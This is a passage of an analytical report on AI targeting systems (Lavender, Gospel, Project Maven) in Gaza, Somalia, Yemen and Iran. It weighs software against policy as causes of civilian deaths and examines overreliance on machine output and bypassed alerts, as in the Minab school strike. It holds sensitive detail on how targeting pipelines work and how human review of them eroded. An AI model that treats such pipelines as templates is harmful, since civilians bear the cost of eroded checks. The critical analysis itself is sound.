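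At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,700 names in about 210 hours. At half an hour each, a hundred analysts working ten hours a day would need roughly 19 days. A large army could manage the longer review, at least for targets that pose no immediate danger. One of Abraham's sources defended the decision not to attempt it. He said a senior commander justified an intelligence officer's time, but for junior militants the army knowingly accepted the software's margin of error and the civilian deaths that came with it.

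### What later reporting adds

Reporting since 2024 has established more about the scale of the Israeli military's computing, and about who died, than about how officers handled individual recommendations. An Associated Press investigation carried by Fortune (2025) used internal company information to show that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI artificial intelligence in March 2024 was nearly 200 times as high as before the week leading up to the 7 October attack. This increase makes it implausible that AI was marginal to the war effort, but it does not show how much of the computing went to targeting rather than translation, logistics or other uses.

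+972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, an August 2025 joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, relied on totals from a classified Israeli database. The database listed 47,653 people whom military intelligence considered active in the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. By May 2025 the army believed it had killed about 8,900 of them, including 1,570 probable deaths. By then Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded 53,000 deaths. If everyone else who died was a civilian, the civilian share was 83 per cent.

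"At least" is too strong because, as the investigation explains, the database left out fighters whom the army could not identify by name and people who fought without belonging to either group. If the recorded dead included 5,000 such people, the civilian share would be about 74 per cent. The Health Ministry's count probably also missed many deaths, which could raise the share again. The army confirmed that the database existed. Its first reply did not dispute the figures, but three weeks later it called them incorrect without saying why.

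Even an exact share would not show what Lavender did, because the figure covers deaths from every kind of attack, including shootings by ground troops and strikes on senior commanders, which did not require a Lavender score. A better test would compare the names Lavender marked with the names in the database, which reportedly came from the armed groups' internal documents. The military could make this comparison, but the journalists could not because they obtained only totals.

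The same investigation gives a reason to distrust any assessment that uses soldiers' reports of whom they killed. An officer in one battalion said the unit recorded about 100 people who were killed in Rafah as terrorists, although all but two had been unarmed. An intelligence source said people "are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death".

In its statement on the two tools, last updated in October 2026, the IDF still rejects the allegations as completely false. The statement describes procedures in some detail but does not give an error rate, the time spent on each target or the number of recommendations that analysts turned down.

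### Which causes needed AI

Even without AI, Israeli commanders would almost certainly have accepted more civilian deaths than before. They issued the order within hours of the attack, and it applied to targets however they had been identified. All of Abraham's sources said that the massacres and kidnappings of 7 October had strongly influenced the policy, and some spoke of a mood of revenge. The highest allowances, of 100 civilians or more, were for strikes on senior Hamas commanders, whom the army did not need a classifier to identify.

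The software only partly explains the lower cut-off. An army under pressure can relax its standards of evidence without software, and The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7, fueling high death toll* reports the Times' finding that the military struck targets with less intelligence than in previous conflicts. B. said that superiors shouted at his unit to bring them more targets, and that on days without enough of them the unit attacked at a lower threshold. A numerical score makes this easier to do on a large scale, because changing one number makes thousands more people targets. Without a score, staff would have had to lower their standards case by case, and some might have objected.

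People had also decided what the score should measure. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the term "Hamas operative" was applied loosely in the training data, which included civil defence workers. The software then searched for people who resembled those workers. Even an algorithm that worked perfectly would have reproduced this error, and an analyst who saw only the final rating could not have noticed it.

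The officers said the army tested the software, decided that it was good enough and told staff to treat its answer much like an order. This policy of deference differs somewhat from the automation bias studied in laboratories, in which people are free to check an aid and fail to do so. The policy can work on people who have no particular faith in machines, so it is compatible with the Israeli experiments that found no evidence of automation bias.

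B. defended the policy by saying that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Angry and exhausted people may well have compiled a worse list, but the officers gave no error rate for lists made by hand. People working by hand would also have produced a much shorter list, so they might have marked fewer civilians even with a higher error rate.

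This increase in the number of targets is the strongest reason to think that AI increased the number of deaths. A source in an earlier +972 report, which Common Dreams summarises, said that staff had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the Gospel could produce 100 in a day. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December 2023. The military said that the Gospel helped it to find enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties. But two people familiar with the campaign told the Washington Post, in an article that the NZ Herald republished, that the software refilled the target bank quickly enough for the bombing to continue without interruption. The pace of the bombing in that period seems to have depended on how quickly the military could find targets.

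The Arab Reform Initiative's essay argues that AI amplified failures in Israeli doctrine and practice but did not cause them. The distinction is not clear-cut, because the effects of the causes multiply. Suppose an army carries out ten strikes a day and each kills three civilians, for a total of 30 deaths. Software then doubles the number of strikes and a new order doubles the deaths per strike, so the total rises to 120. Either change alone would have raised it to 60. Of the 90 additional deaths, 30 needed only the software, 30 needed only the order, and 30 required both.

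The software's effect on the number of strikes also had a limit. Lavender could still supply the names of junior militants, but E. said that the army stopped bombing them, mainly to save munitions because it feared a second war with Hezbollah in Lebanon.

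## Project Maven from Somalia to Yemen

Project Maven began in 2017 as a US Defense Department effort to label drone video with software. It grew into the Maven Smart System, which American forces now use to find targets and organise strikes. Maven has been in service through several conflicts and under presidents with very different policies, so researchers can compare how the United States used force before and after the software arrived.

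US strikes in Somalia became more frequent after Maven reached American forces there in December 2017, and monitors recorded three times as many civilian deaths. In Yemen, US strikes became far deadlier in 2025. Changes in US policy probably explain most of the increase in both countries, but the US military has not released the records that would show how much the software contributed.

### From drone video to a targeting platform

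Project Maven first aimed to deal with a backlog of video, as American drones were filming far more than analysts could watch. According to the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, algorithms were to search the video for objects and sort them into categories. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, put Colonel Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer, in charge. Google supplied early technology but left in 2018, after more than 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest. Palantir, a data analysis company, became the main partner.

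The early algorithms were crude. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist and author of a 2026 book on the project, says in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* that Microsoft, one of the contractors, at one point reduced its categories to people and vehicles. Experienced analysts could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a basket of groceries, but the algorithms could not, and an object might fill as few as three pixels. The Pentagon had hoped to distinguish men, women and children, but software that labelled them all "person" gave a crew little help in deciding who was a civilian.

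*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the project moved from analysing intelligence to directing fire. Cukor partnered with the 18th Airborne Corps, an army formation that deploys at short notice. Together they developed the Maven Smart System through the Scarlet Dragon exercises, which started with simulations and ended with live rounds fired at practice targets. Engineers worked beside the soldiers and revised the software every 90 days. Some operators switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy falling. Calibrated reliance requires this, but it depends on operators noticing the decline.

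After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States used Maven to send Ukrainian forces "points of interest", a phrase chosen to avoid calling them targets. Manson describes one case in which the Ukrainians hit a suspected mobile missile launcher 18 minutes after the Americans reported it. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make the Maven Smart System a permanent programme with its own budget line, days after the system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran.

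### Detection, data fusion and approval

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains how the system's parts fit together. Computer vision models scan satellite images and drone video. When they find something that resembles the objects in their training data, a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen. A detection indicates that there may be a truck, for example, at a certain place, but it includes no information about who owns the truck.

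In a step called data fusion, the system then places the detection on a map with other information about the area, such as radar returns, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly forces. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into its version in 2024. Before Maven, analysts carried information by hand between separate systems, and Cukor estimates that they spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it.

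An analyst confirms or corrects the label. If the object looks like a target, a user can select it and see which aircraft or other weapons could attack it, ranked by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. A strike request goes up the chain of command through the same software. After approval, it goes to the unit that will fire, and then back to analysts who assess the damage.

Fusion can improve human checks on the computer's output. The Patriot crew in 2003 had almost nothing to compare with the computer's classification, whereas a Maven user who doubts a yellow box can look at radar or signals from the same place on the same screen. The benefit depends on the sources being independent. If an old database entry led someone to point a drone at a building, the entry and the drone video are not independent evidence that the building is military.

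CSIS concludes that the system can speed up decisions without loss of rigour or judgement, but gives no error rates to support this. Manson is less confident. GZERO Media (2026) reports Manson's finding that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards, and that staff are losing the ability to cross-check at that pace.

### Twenty people in place of two thousand

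The best-known figure about Maven comes from the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Probasco writes that the 18th Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 people, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. That cell drew on more than 2,000 people, and many regard it as the most efficient in US military history.

This measures how much targeting work a given number of staff can do. General Michael Kurilla, who then led the corps, judged the developers by the efficiency of targeting. Probasco does not report how many targets each cell identified correctly, and an exercise with practice targets cannot show how many civilians a faster process would kill or spare. The saving in staff also depends on who is counted. Palantir's chief technology officer, quoted by Democracy Now!, says planning for the 2003 war took 50 to 100 people six months for about 1,000 targets.

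Probasco reports that army leaders want units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. A cell of 20 working at that rate would have 72 seconds of staff time per decision, shared among everyone who examined the evidence, chose a weapon and gave approval. Many rejections would take less than that, leaving more time for the other decisions, but hardly enough to wait for a second source.

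### Detection accuracy

In test results published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Manson's book puts the accuracy of Maven's first models below 30 per cent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 per cent. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the book, reports that models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan managed 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. Snow in Ukraine and tanks that had lost their turrets also confused the algorithms.

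These numbers are out of date. CSIS reports that the system has improved dramatically since 2024, but the evidence it offers concerns speed and the number of users. Accuracy is probably now much higher than 60 per cent, but without a published figure, nobody outside the military can say how much higher, or in which terrain.

An aid that is less accurate than its users can still help them. Suppose the 2024 figures meant that analysts found 84 per cent of the real targets in a set of images and Maven found 60 per cent. If their misses were independent, the two together would miss 6.4 per cent (0.16 × 0.40). But they would often miss the same objects, such as a tank under snow, so the gain would be smaller. Together they would also produce more false alarms than either alone, and the number of false alarms cannot be calculated from a single percentage for correct identifications.

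### The vehicle at Barisha

In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a farm labourer named Barakat was going home from an olive press with two friends. Most of the American surveillance was directed at the compound. Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. The attack killed both of Barakat's friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some use of his left hand.

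The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. Maven's role became public only with Manson's book in 2026, so nobody outside the military could have asked about it during the first review.

Shabibi implies that the vehicle Maven detected was the one carrying Barakat. If so, the software correctly detected a vehicle. The mistake was treating the men inside as a threat, which a more accurate detector would not have prevented. But without the software, the commander might never have known the vehicle was there, and the deaths might not have happened.

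If the vehicle had carried Islamic State fighters, the same detection might have saved American lives. Better detection brings more people to a commander's attention, and what happens to them depends on how much evidence of hostility the commander requires. A commander in the middle of a raid, with perhaps a minute or two to decide, may require very little.

### Somalia before and after December 2017

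One strike cannot show whether Maven changed the use of force in general. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the version of the investigation published by Airwars, examines whether there was a wider pattern in Somalia, where the United States had been attacking the armed group al-Shabaab for years. According to Manson, Maven arrived at Baledogle, an airbase used by US special forces, in December 2017. Airwars compared the strikes it had recorded in the two years before Maven's arrival with those in the two years after.

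| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Bot Mutiny reports the Airwars figures in the first three rows, and the last row is calculated from them. Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher death rate per strike accounts for the other 19.

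There is only weak evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and a little more than one in five of 153 is just over 30. If the risk had not changed, a gap that large would still occur by chance roughly one time in four.

It is also hard to establish who carried out a strike in Somalia and whom it killed. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that several forces operate there and that counts with broad inclusion criteria can attribute other countries' attacks to the United States. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* puts civilian deaths since 2007 at 91 to 167, counting only incidents with fair evidence or American confirmation. The minimum figures for the four years around Maven's arrival total 104, more than the minimum of 91 for the whole campaign, so they probably include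 some incidents with weaker evidence.

The official count is not a credible alternative. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties from hundreds of strikes and raids over more than a decade. The US has since raised its count of confirmed deaths to five.

### The rules changed first

In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, the Trump administration designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The new rules relaxed both conditions, lowering the thresholds for identification and accepted harm. The Nation's *Death From Above* adds that the military could now attack anyone it considered a member of al-Shabaab, whereas previously the person also had to pose a threat to the United States. It also reports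 that fewer agencies had to vet an attack. Officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors.

Maven cannot have caused the first part of the increase. The Nation reported in March 2019 that the military had acknowledged 47 strikes in 2018 and 27 so far in 2019, and quoted an Amnesty International adviser who put the total for the previous two years at over 100. That leaves at least 26 strikes for the last nine months of 2017, or about three a month, nearly all of them before Maven was in use. Under President Obama the average had been one every two months, though probably higher towards the end. In 2018 it was about four a month, so most of the increase had already happened by the start of that year.

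Strikes were also harming civilians before the software was in use. The Intercept (2019) describes a strike on 12 November 2017 that killed three civilian men who had gone to work in their fields. Amnesty said the broader mandate had created the conditions for such incidents.

The new rules do not fully explain the increase in strikes. In early 2019 American forces were carrying out about nine strikes a month, more than twice the rate of 2018, even though the designation was by then two years old. Maven may have contributed by finding more targets, which was one of its purposes, but more aircraft, better informants or a commander with different priorities could have had the same effect.

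The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 219 strikes in Somalia in Trump's first term, 51 in Biden's four years and at least 190 in less than a year and a half of Trump's second term. The software kept improving throughout, yet strikes fell by three-quarters and then rose to their highest rate ever. It is not public how much American forces in Somalia relied on Maven under Biden, but the pattern is much easier to explain by who was president than by what the software could do.

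Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This fairly answers the claim that Maven protects civilians, which a Palantir spokesperson repeated when asked about the findings. However, looser rules could have hidden any improvement in precision. The data also cannot show that Maven made matters worse, and Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed.

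One of the few strikes to receive a detailed official inquiry killed a woman and her young daughter on 1 April 2018, after Maven had reached Somalia. The findings point to human failures. According to The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter*, a secret military investigation blamed faulty intelligence and rushed, imprecise targeting by a team whose members considered themselves inexperienced. It also found that the strike had complied with the rules of engagement.

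### Two campaigns in Yemen

In Yemen, the same targeting platform stayed in use while policy changed. From January 2024 to January 2025, American and British aircraft attacked the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of the country, in response to its attacks on shipping. The United States began a separate and more intense campaign on 15 March 2025. Central Command ran the American side of both campaigns. C4ISRNET reports that General Kurilla had brought elements of Maven to Central Command when he moved there from the 18th Airborne Corps.

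According to Middle East Eye, Airwars recorded at least 224 civilian deaths from the 2025 campaign, which lasted less than two months, and at least 258 from all US actions in Yemen between 2002 and the start of that campaign. The earlier total does not separate the 2024 campaign from previous attacks on al-Qaeda, but the Yemen Data Project, an independent monitor, compares the 2024 and 2025 campaigns directly.

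| Yemen Data Project | January 2024 to January 2025 | 15 March to 6 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 months | 53 days |
| Strikes | Fewer than 339 | 339 |
| Civilians killed | 21 | At least 238 |
| Civilians killed per day | 0.06 | 4.5 |

The number of strikes in the earlier campaign depends on how they are counted. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites a report of 930 American airstrikes between December 2023 and January 2025, a figure that must use a different unit. The conclusion that strikes became deadlier holds whichever count is used. The 2025 campaign killed 0.7 civilians per strike, and the earlier campaign would have matched that rate only if it had consisted of just 30 strikes.

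Estimates of the 2025 civilian death toll vary less than might be expected. Mwatana, a Yemeni human rights organisation, counts 208 civilians killed, while Common Dreams reports that the Pentagon has acknowledged 153. Even the lower figure is seven times the Yemen Data Project's count for the whole earlier campaign.

The choice of targets accounts for much of the difference. In April 2025, one attack on the port of Ras Isa killed about 80 civilians. Central Command said it had bombed the port to stop the Houthis receiving fuel, and a port can be found without computer vision. ACLED (2025), which collects data on armed conflicts, noted at the start of the campaign that American aircraft had begun striking urban neighbourhoods, and linked this to the higher death toll. The earlier campaign had concentrated on fixed military sites and mobile weapons. According to The Guardian, Airwars also interprets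 the toll as a sign that policy had changed.

Even excluding the deaths at Ras Isa, the 2025 campaign killed almost 0.5 civilians per strike. Policy probably explains much of this too, but the software was also changing. In November 2024, towards the end of the first campaign, Palantir announced that it would bring Anthropic's language model Claude to classified networks. If Central Command was using Claude by March 2025, the second campaign had both looser restraints and a faster way to produce targets. These figures are not evidence about the threshold for resorting to force, because they do not show whether Maven influenced the president's decision to start bombing.

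### Records that could separate software from policy

The US military says it cannot always tell which strikes involved AI. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) describes how an American strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in February 2024. That night US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer said afterwards that Maven had helped identify them. The Pentagon later accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent the family a letter of condolence.

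When journalists asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that it was used at any point in the targeting process, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among the 85. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found that they do not examine the technology used to choose targets.

A useful record would show, for every strike, whether software or a person first identified the target, what other evidence the analyst consulted and for how long, which rules were in force, who approved the attack, how many civilians planners expected it to harm, and how many it did harm. It would also need to include rejected targets, because a list of completed strikes would not show how often staff rejected a target. If the rejection rate fell from half to a tenth after Maven arrived, while the quality of the candidates stayed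 the same, that would suggest staff were scrutinising them less closely.

With such records, researchers could compare units that received the software at different times but operated under the same rules. Suppose two units each carry out ten strikes a month. One receives Maven, and then new rules apply to both. If the unit with Maven rises to 18 strikes and the other to 14, the rules account for about four of the first unit's eight additional strikes and Maven for the other four. This works only if strikes would have changed by the same amount in both units without Maven, so the comparison could mislead if the military gave Maven first to the unit that expected the heaviest fighting.

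An experiment could test how Maven's labels affect analysts' accuracy. Analysts would review old drone footage of people whose identities are now known. Half the analysts would see Maven's labels and half would not, and both groups would have the same deadline. Researchers could then count the fighters missed and the civilians wrongly nominated in each group. They would also learn whether analysts with the labels overlook things outside the yellow boxes, as Skitka's students overlooked gauges when their aid gave no alert.

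Lawfare has published an argument that the real problem is the Pentagon's flawed process for selecting targets, not AI. The two are hard to separate in practice, because faster software lets a flawed process handle more targets. Much of the information needed to answer the question about al-Rawi may already exist. The Maven Smart System carries the approval requests and can store the damage assessments, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of the programme, has a standard label for intelligence products generated by AI. If that label stayed attached to a target until the damage assessment, Central Command could answer the question.

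## The Minab school strike in the 2026 Iran war

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, American cruise missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children. The main American targeting database still listed the building as part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, although it had been a school for about a decade.

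People made this mistake years before the Maven Smart System handled the target. The case against the software concerns what happened later, when commanders wanted more than 1,000 targets for the first 24 hours, Maven let staff prepare them much faster than before, and some of those staff expected Maven to warn them if intelligence was out of date.

Almost all of this comes from anonymous officials. Some were directly involved in the Pentagon's investigation and described it to Bloomberg, whose account appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for months. AhlulBayt News Agency's *How Did AI Fail Trump in His War Against Iran?*, an Iranian summary of a Newsweek analysis from late November 2026, reports that the Pentagon had still not announced the results. The US government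 has not publicly accepted responsibility, and officials who talk to journalists may want to shift the blame from commanders to software, or from software to staff cuts.

### The morning of the strike

The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* draws on video, satellite images and interviews. The strike happened on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40, and the school's staff phoned parents to ask them to collect their children. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country would close. One father picked up his ten-year-old son and offered a lift to two young relatives, who said their own father was on his way. Ten minutes later he heard the explosions. The provincial governor said the strike happened at around 10:45, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

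The attack hit at least five buildings in the compound. Officials cited by Bloomberg said two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds, while Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that three missiles struck the compound in rapid succession. The Associated Press could not establish how many missiles hit the school itself.

The best count of the dead comes from Airwars, which spent months identifying them from public sources. It named 157 people, of whom 123 were children aged 13 or younger and 34 were adults, including 26 staff and five parents. Airwars puts the full toll between 157 and 168. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports Amnesty International's figure of 156 dead, including 120 children. A United Nations fact-finding mission attributed at least 178 deaths to two American strikes that day, 22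 of them in another town, Lamerd, which leaves 156 for Minab.

Iranian official figures are higher and less consistent. Authorities told the New York Times in March that at least 175 people had died, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). Some state media reports gave 168 as the total number of deaths, while others said 168 children and 14 adults had died. The Airwars list makes it much more likely that 168 was the total. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* quoted an Iranian-American journalist who doubted the early figures because they all came from the regime, and asked what boys were doing in a girls' school. The Associated Press later found that the school taught boys and girls in separate rooms.

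### An old entry in the database

The school building had once belonged to the neighbouring base. According to Straight Arrow News, satellite images from 2013 show the two in a single compound, and images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. Bloomberg's analysis of commercial images dates the completed walls to 2017. A picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. ProPublica cites investigations which found that maps had marked the building as a school since at least 2013.

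In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to MIDB, the official database the military uses to develop targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarising an earlier Bloomberg report, describes MIDB as a 1980s system that still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times, but nobody corrected its entry in the database. Officers at US Central Command, which ran the attack, later used the outdated data to work out the coordinates for the strike.

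The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, according to The Decoder. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the walls were up and the playground painted. Newer imagery alone might therefore not have saved the school. A reviewer also had to look for signs of civilian use, or compare the image with one from before the wall. Confirming only that a building stood at the given coordinates would not have shown that it was a school.

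The UN mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. The Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission ruled out both a stray missile and collateral damage from an attack on the base. This fits the officials' account of a wrong database entry. The missiles hit where the planners had aimed them, so more accurate weapons would not have prevented the strike.

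### A thousand targets in a day

The Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, and planners looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. This made military sense, because an air force that spreads its first thousand strikes over a week gives the enemy six days to move its missile launchers and fire them. But according to The New Indian Express's account of Bloomberg's reporting, diplomatic talks had collapsed shortly before the operation, which left only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets.

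The Guard's navy ranked high on Central Command's target list. The Minab site, still classified as a Guard facility, was entered into Maven with other candidates, and Maven's output included it among the targets recommended for the first day. Staff once needed hours to prepare such lists and check how each target served the operation's aims. According to the Los Angeles Times, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes.

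The pace then slowed but stayed high. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. That is about 325 a day after the first day, roughly a third of the opening rate.

At such numbers, even good records produce many mistakes. If 99 in every 100 entries were correct, a list of 1,000 targets would still contain ten wrong ones, and the number of people killed at those ten would depend on what stood there. American records on Iran were probably worse. CNN reported in July that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old (cited in Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). Analysts had updated mobile and higher-threat targets first and left fixed sites for later. That order was reasonable for finding missile launchers, which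 move. But the use of a fixed building can also change, and the records most likely to be wrong about this were the ones analysts had not yet updated.

The investigators' officials complained about the volume and haste of targeting, and did not blame Maven for choosing a bad target from good data. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, makes a related criticism in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). He argues that commanders use AI targeting systems mainly to generate as many potential targets as possible, and that leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory.

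### What staff expected Maven to flag

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said some Central Command personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence on potential targets. It is not clear why they expected this.

If the officials are right, this was an error of omission, like those of the students in Skitka's 1999 experiment who overlooked their gauges when no alert came. Suppose an analyst opens the Minab entry and sees a naval facility with no warning beside it. If she believes that Maven checks the age of every record, she will assume this one is current and move to the next target. But if Maven does no such check, she has skipped the search that would have found the school. This can happen even when the software works as its makers intended.

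Personnel at Central Command seem to have misunderstood what Maven did, whereas Skitka's students knew what their aid was for. It is much easier to correct that misunderstanding, by telling staff that the software does not check how old the intelligence is, than to keep people alert to the rare failures of an aid that does check.

Nobody has said publicly that the people who handled the Minab entry held this belief. The New Indian Express also cites Bloomberg's finding that confidence in the military label stayed high at every stage of review. Staff who are sure of a record may not check it, with or without software.

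### The warnings that commanders bypassed

Cohen's July report for CNN, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites three sources who said that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets did contain alerts marking intelligence as old and in need of verification, and that senior commanders bypassed them. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. A commander who approves a strike despite such a warning has disregarded an automated caution that deserved attention. This is closer to algorithm aversion and is not an error of omission.

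Both accounts could be true of different people. Senior commanders may have known that many of the records were old, while staff later in the targeting process saw an entry in Maven with no warning and assumed it was current. No public account explains whether the databases' alerts also appeared in Maven. If they did, the staff who expected Maven to flag old intelligence were right, and whoever ignored the flags was at fault. If they did not, those staff were relying on Maven for warnings that appeared only in the databases.

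The alerts may also have been too common to help. If 600 of 1,000 records carried the same warning, it would not have made a school stand out. Commanders could still have postponed the oldest entries or rechecked only those near places where civilians lived. They lowered the identification threshold by approving the entries as they stood. They could have done this without AI, but they might have felt less able to if each target had still needed hours of staff work.

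### The view that people were to blame

Former military officials quickly rejected the idea that AI was responsible. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that they blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and compile target lists over many years. Those people had missed the new walls in the satellite images, and had missed or failed to record public information about the school, which Reuters found in Iranian business listings. The officials argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since software can compare images and search far more material than analysts can. The New York Times (2026) also reported that officials thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause and human error was more likely.

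The former officials' account of where the error began has held up well. Bloomberg's later sources, who had worked on the investigation, also say it began with the outdated record. They also cite haste and reliance on Maven, which the former officials might not have known about when they spoke, less than three weeks after the strike. The claim that AI could have caught the mistake is plausible too, but nobody appears to have assigned that task to Maven, although some staff reportedly thought somebody had.

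Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts told Bloomberg that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data, but that users of such tools often understand them differently from what the contract says. Central Command's staff may therefore have relied on a check that did not exist, even if Palantir is right about its obligations.

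The established role of the language model Claude was smaller than some headlines implied. The military had been using it within Maven since late 2024. Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents, and The New York Times reports that it helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. Klare writes that the combined system can also produce target lists by category and rank them. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but the officials quoted elsewhere do not say this. The error about Minab was already in the database, and no public account shows that Claude processed the entry.

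### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

An earlier American mistake supports the former officials. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, a US bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had meant to hit the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency a few hundred metres away. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that July that an officer had the procurement agency's street address and estimated its position on a map by comparing it with addresses on parallel streets, a method never intended for aiming bombs. He said the military databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at its former address, though it had moved in 1996.

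One intelligence officer doubted that the building was the right target and telephoned colleagues about it, but the strike went ahead. China has never accepted that it was an accident.

The Belgrade case closely resembles Minab. In both, a database had not recorded a change made years earlier, someone inside the system had noticed a problem, and later reviews added little because the reviewers relied on the same faulty records. But Belgrade involved no machine learning, and there was no list of a thousand targets to get through. Tenet said it was the only target the CIA had nominated in the campaign. People can therefore make this kind of mistake without AI and without much time pressure.

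However, the 1999 Belgrade embassy bombing does not prove that AI and haste made no difference in 2026. That mistake began with one officer's improvised method for locating a single building. Old records on fixed sites, the weakness behind the Minab strike, affected much of the target list, which Central Command worked through in days. Comparing error rates would require the number of wrong targets in each campaign, and nobody outside the government has that number for Iran.

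### The missing civilian-harm review

The Pentagon had created a staff whose job included finding schools on target lists. After an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, it adopted the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response plan in 2022. According to ProPublica, about 200 people came to work on it, including roughly 30 at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Before an operation, they were to map where civilians lived and moved, and to check and update the no-strike list. They also helped develop options with less risk to civilians.

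Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, dismantled most of this programme in 2025. Bloomberg's sources put the cut at roughly 90 per cent across several teams, leaving fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, although ProPublica reports that the command refilled a few posts to help with the Iran campaign. No member of the team reviewed the Minab site. The officials attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision not to involve the team in planning, so a larger team might not have been consulted either.

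Former personnel told ProPublica that, under the old framework, work on Iran would have begun months before the war. It is uncertain whether that work would have saved the school, and the officials Bloomberg cited did not claim to know. Wes Bryant, who joined the centre in 2024 and has become a public critic of the administration, told the Associated Press that the no-strike list was already well known to be out of date when he worked there. A reviewer who only looked up Minab on that list might have found nothing. But updating the list was part of the centre's work, and Bryant says the cuts stopped that work.

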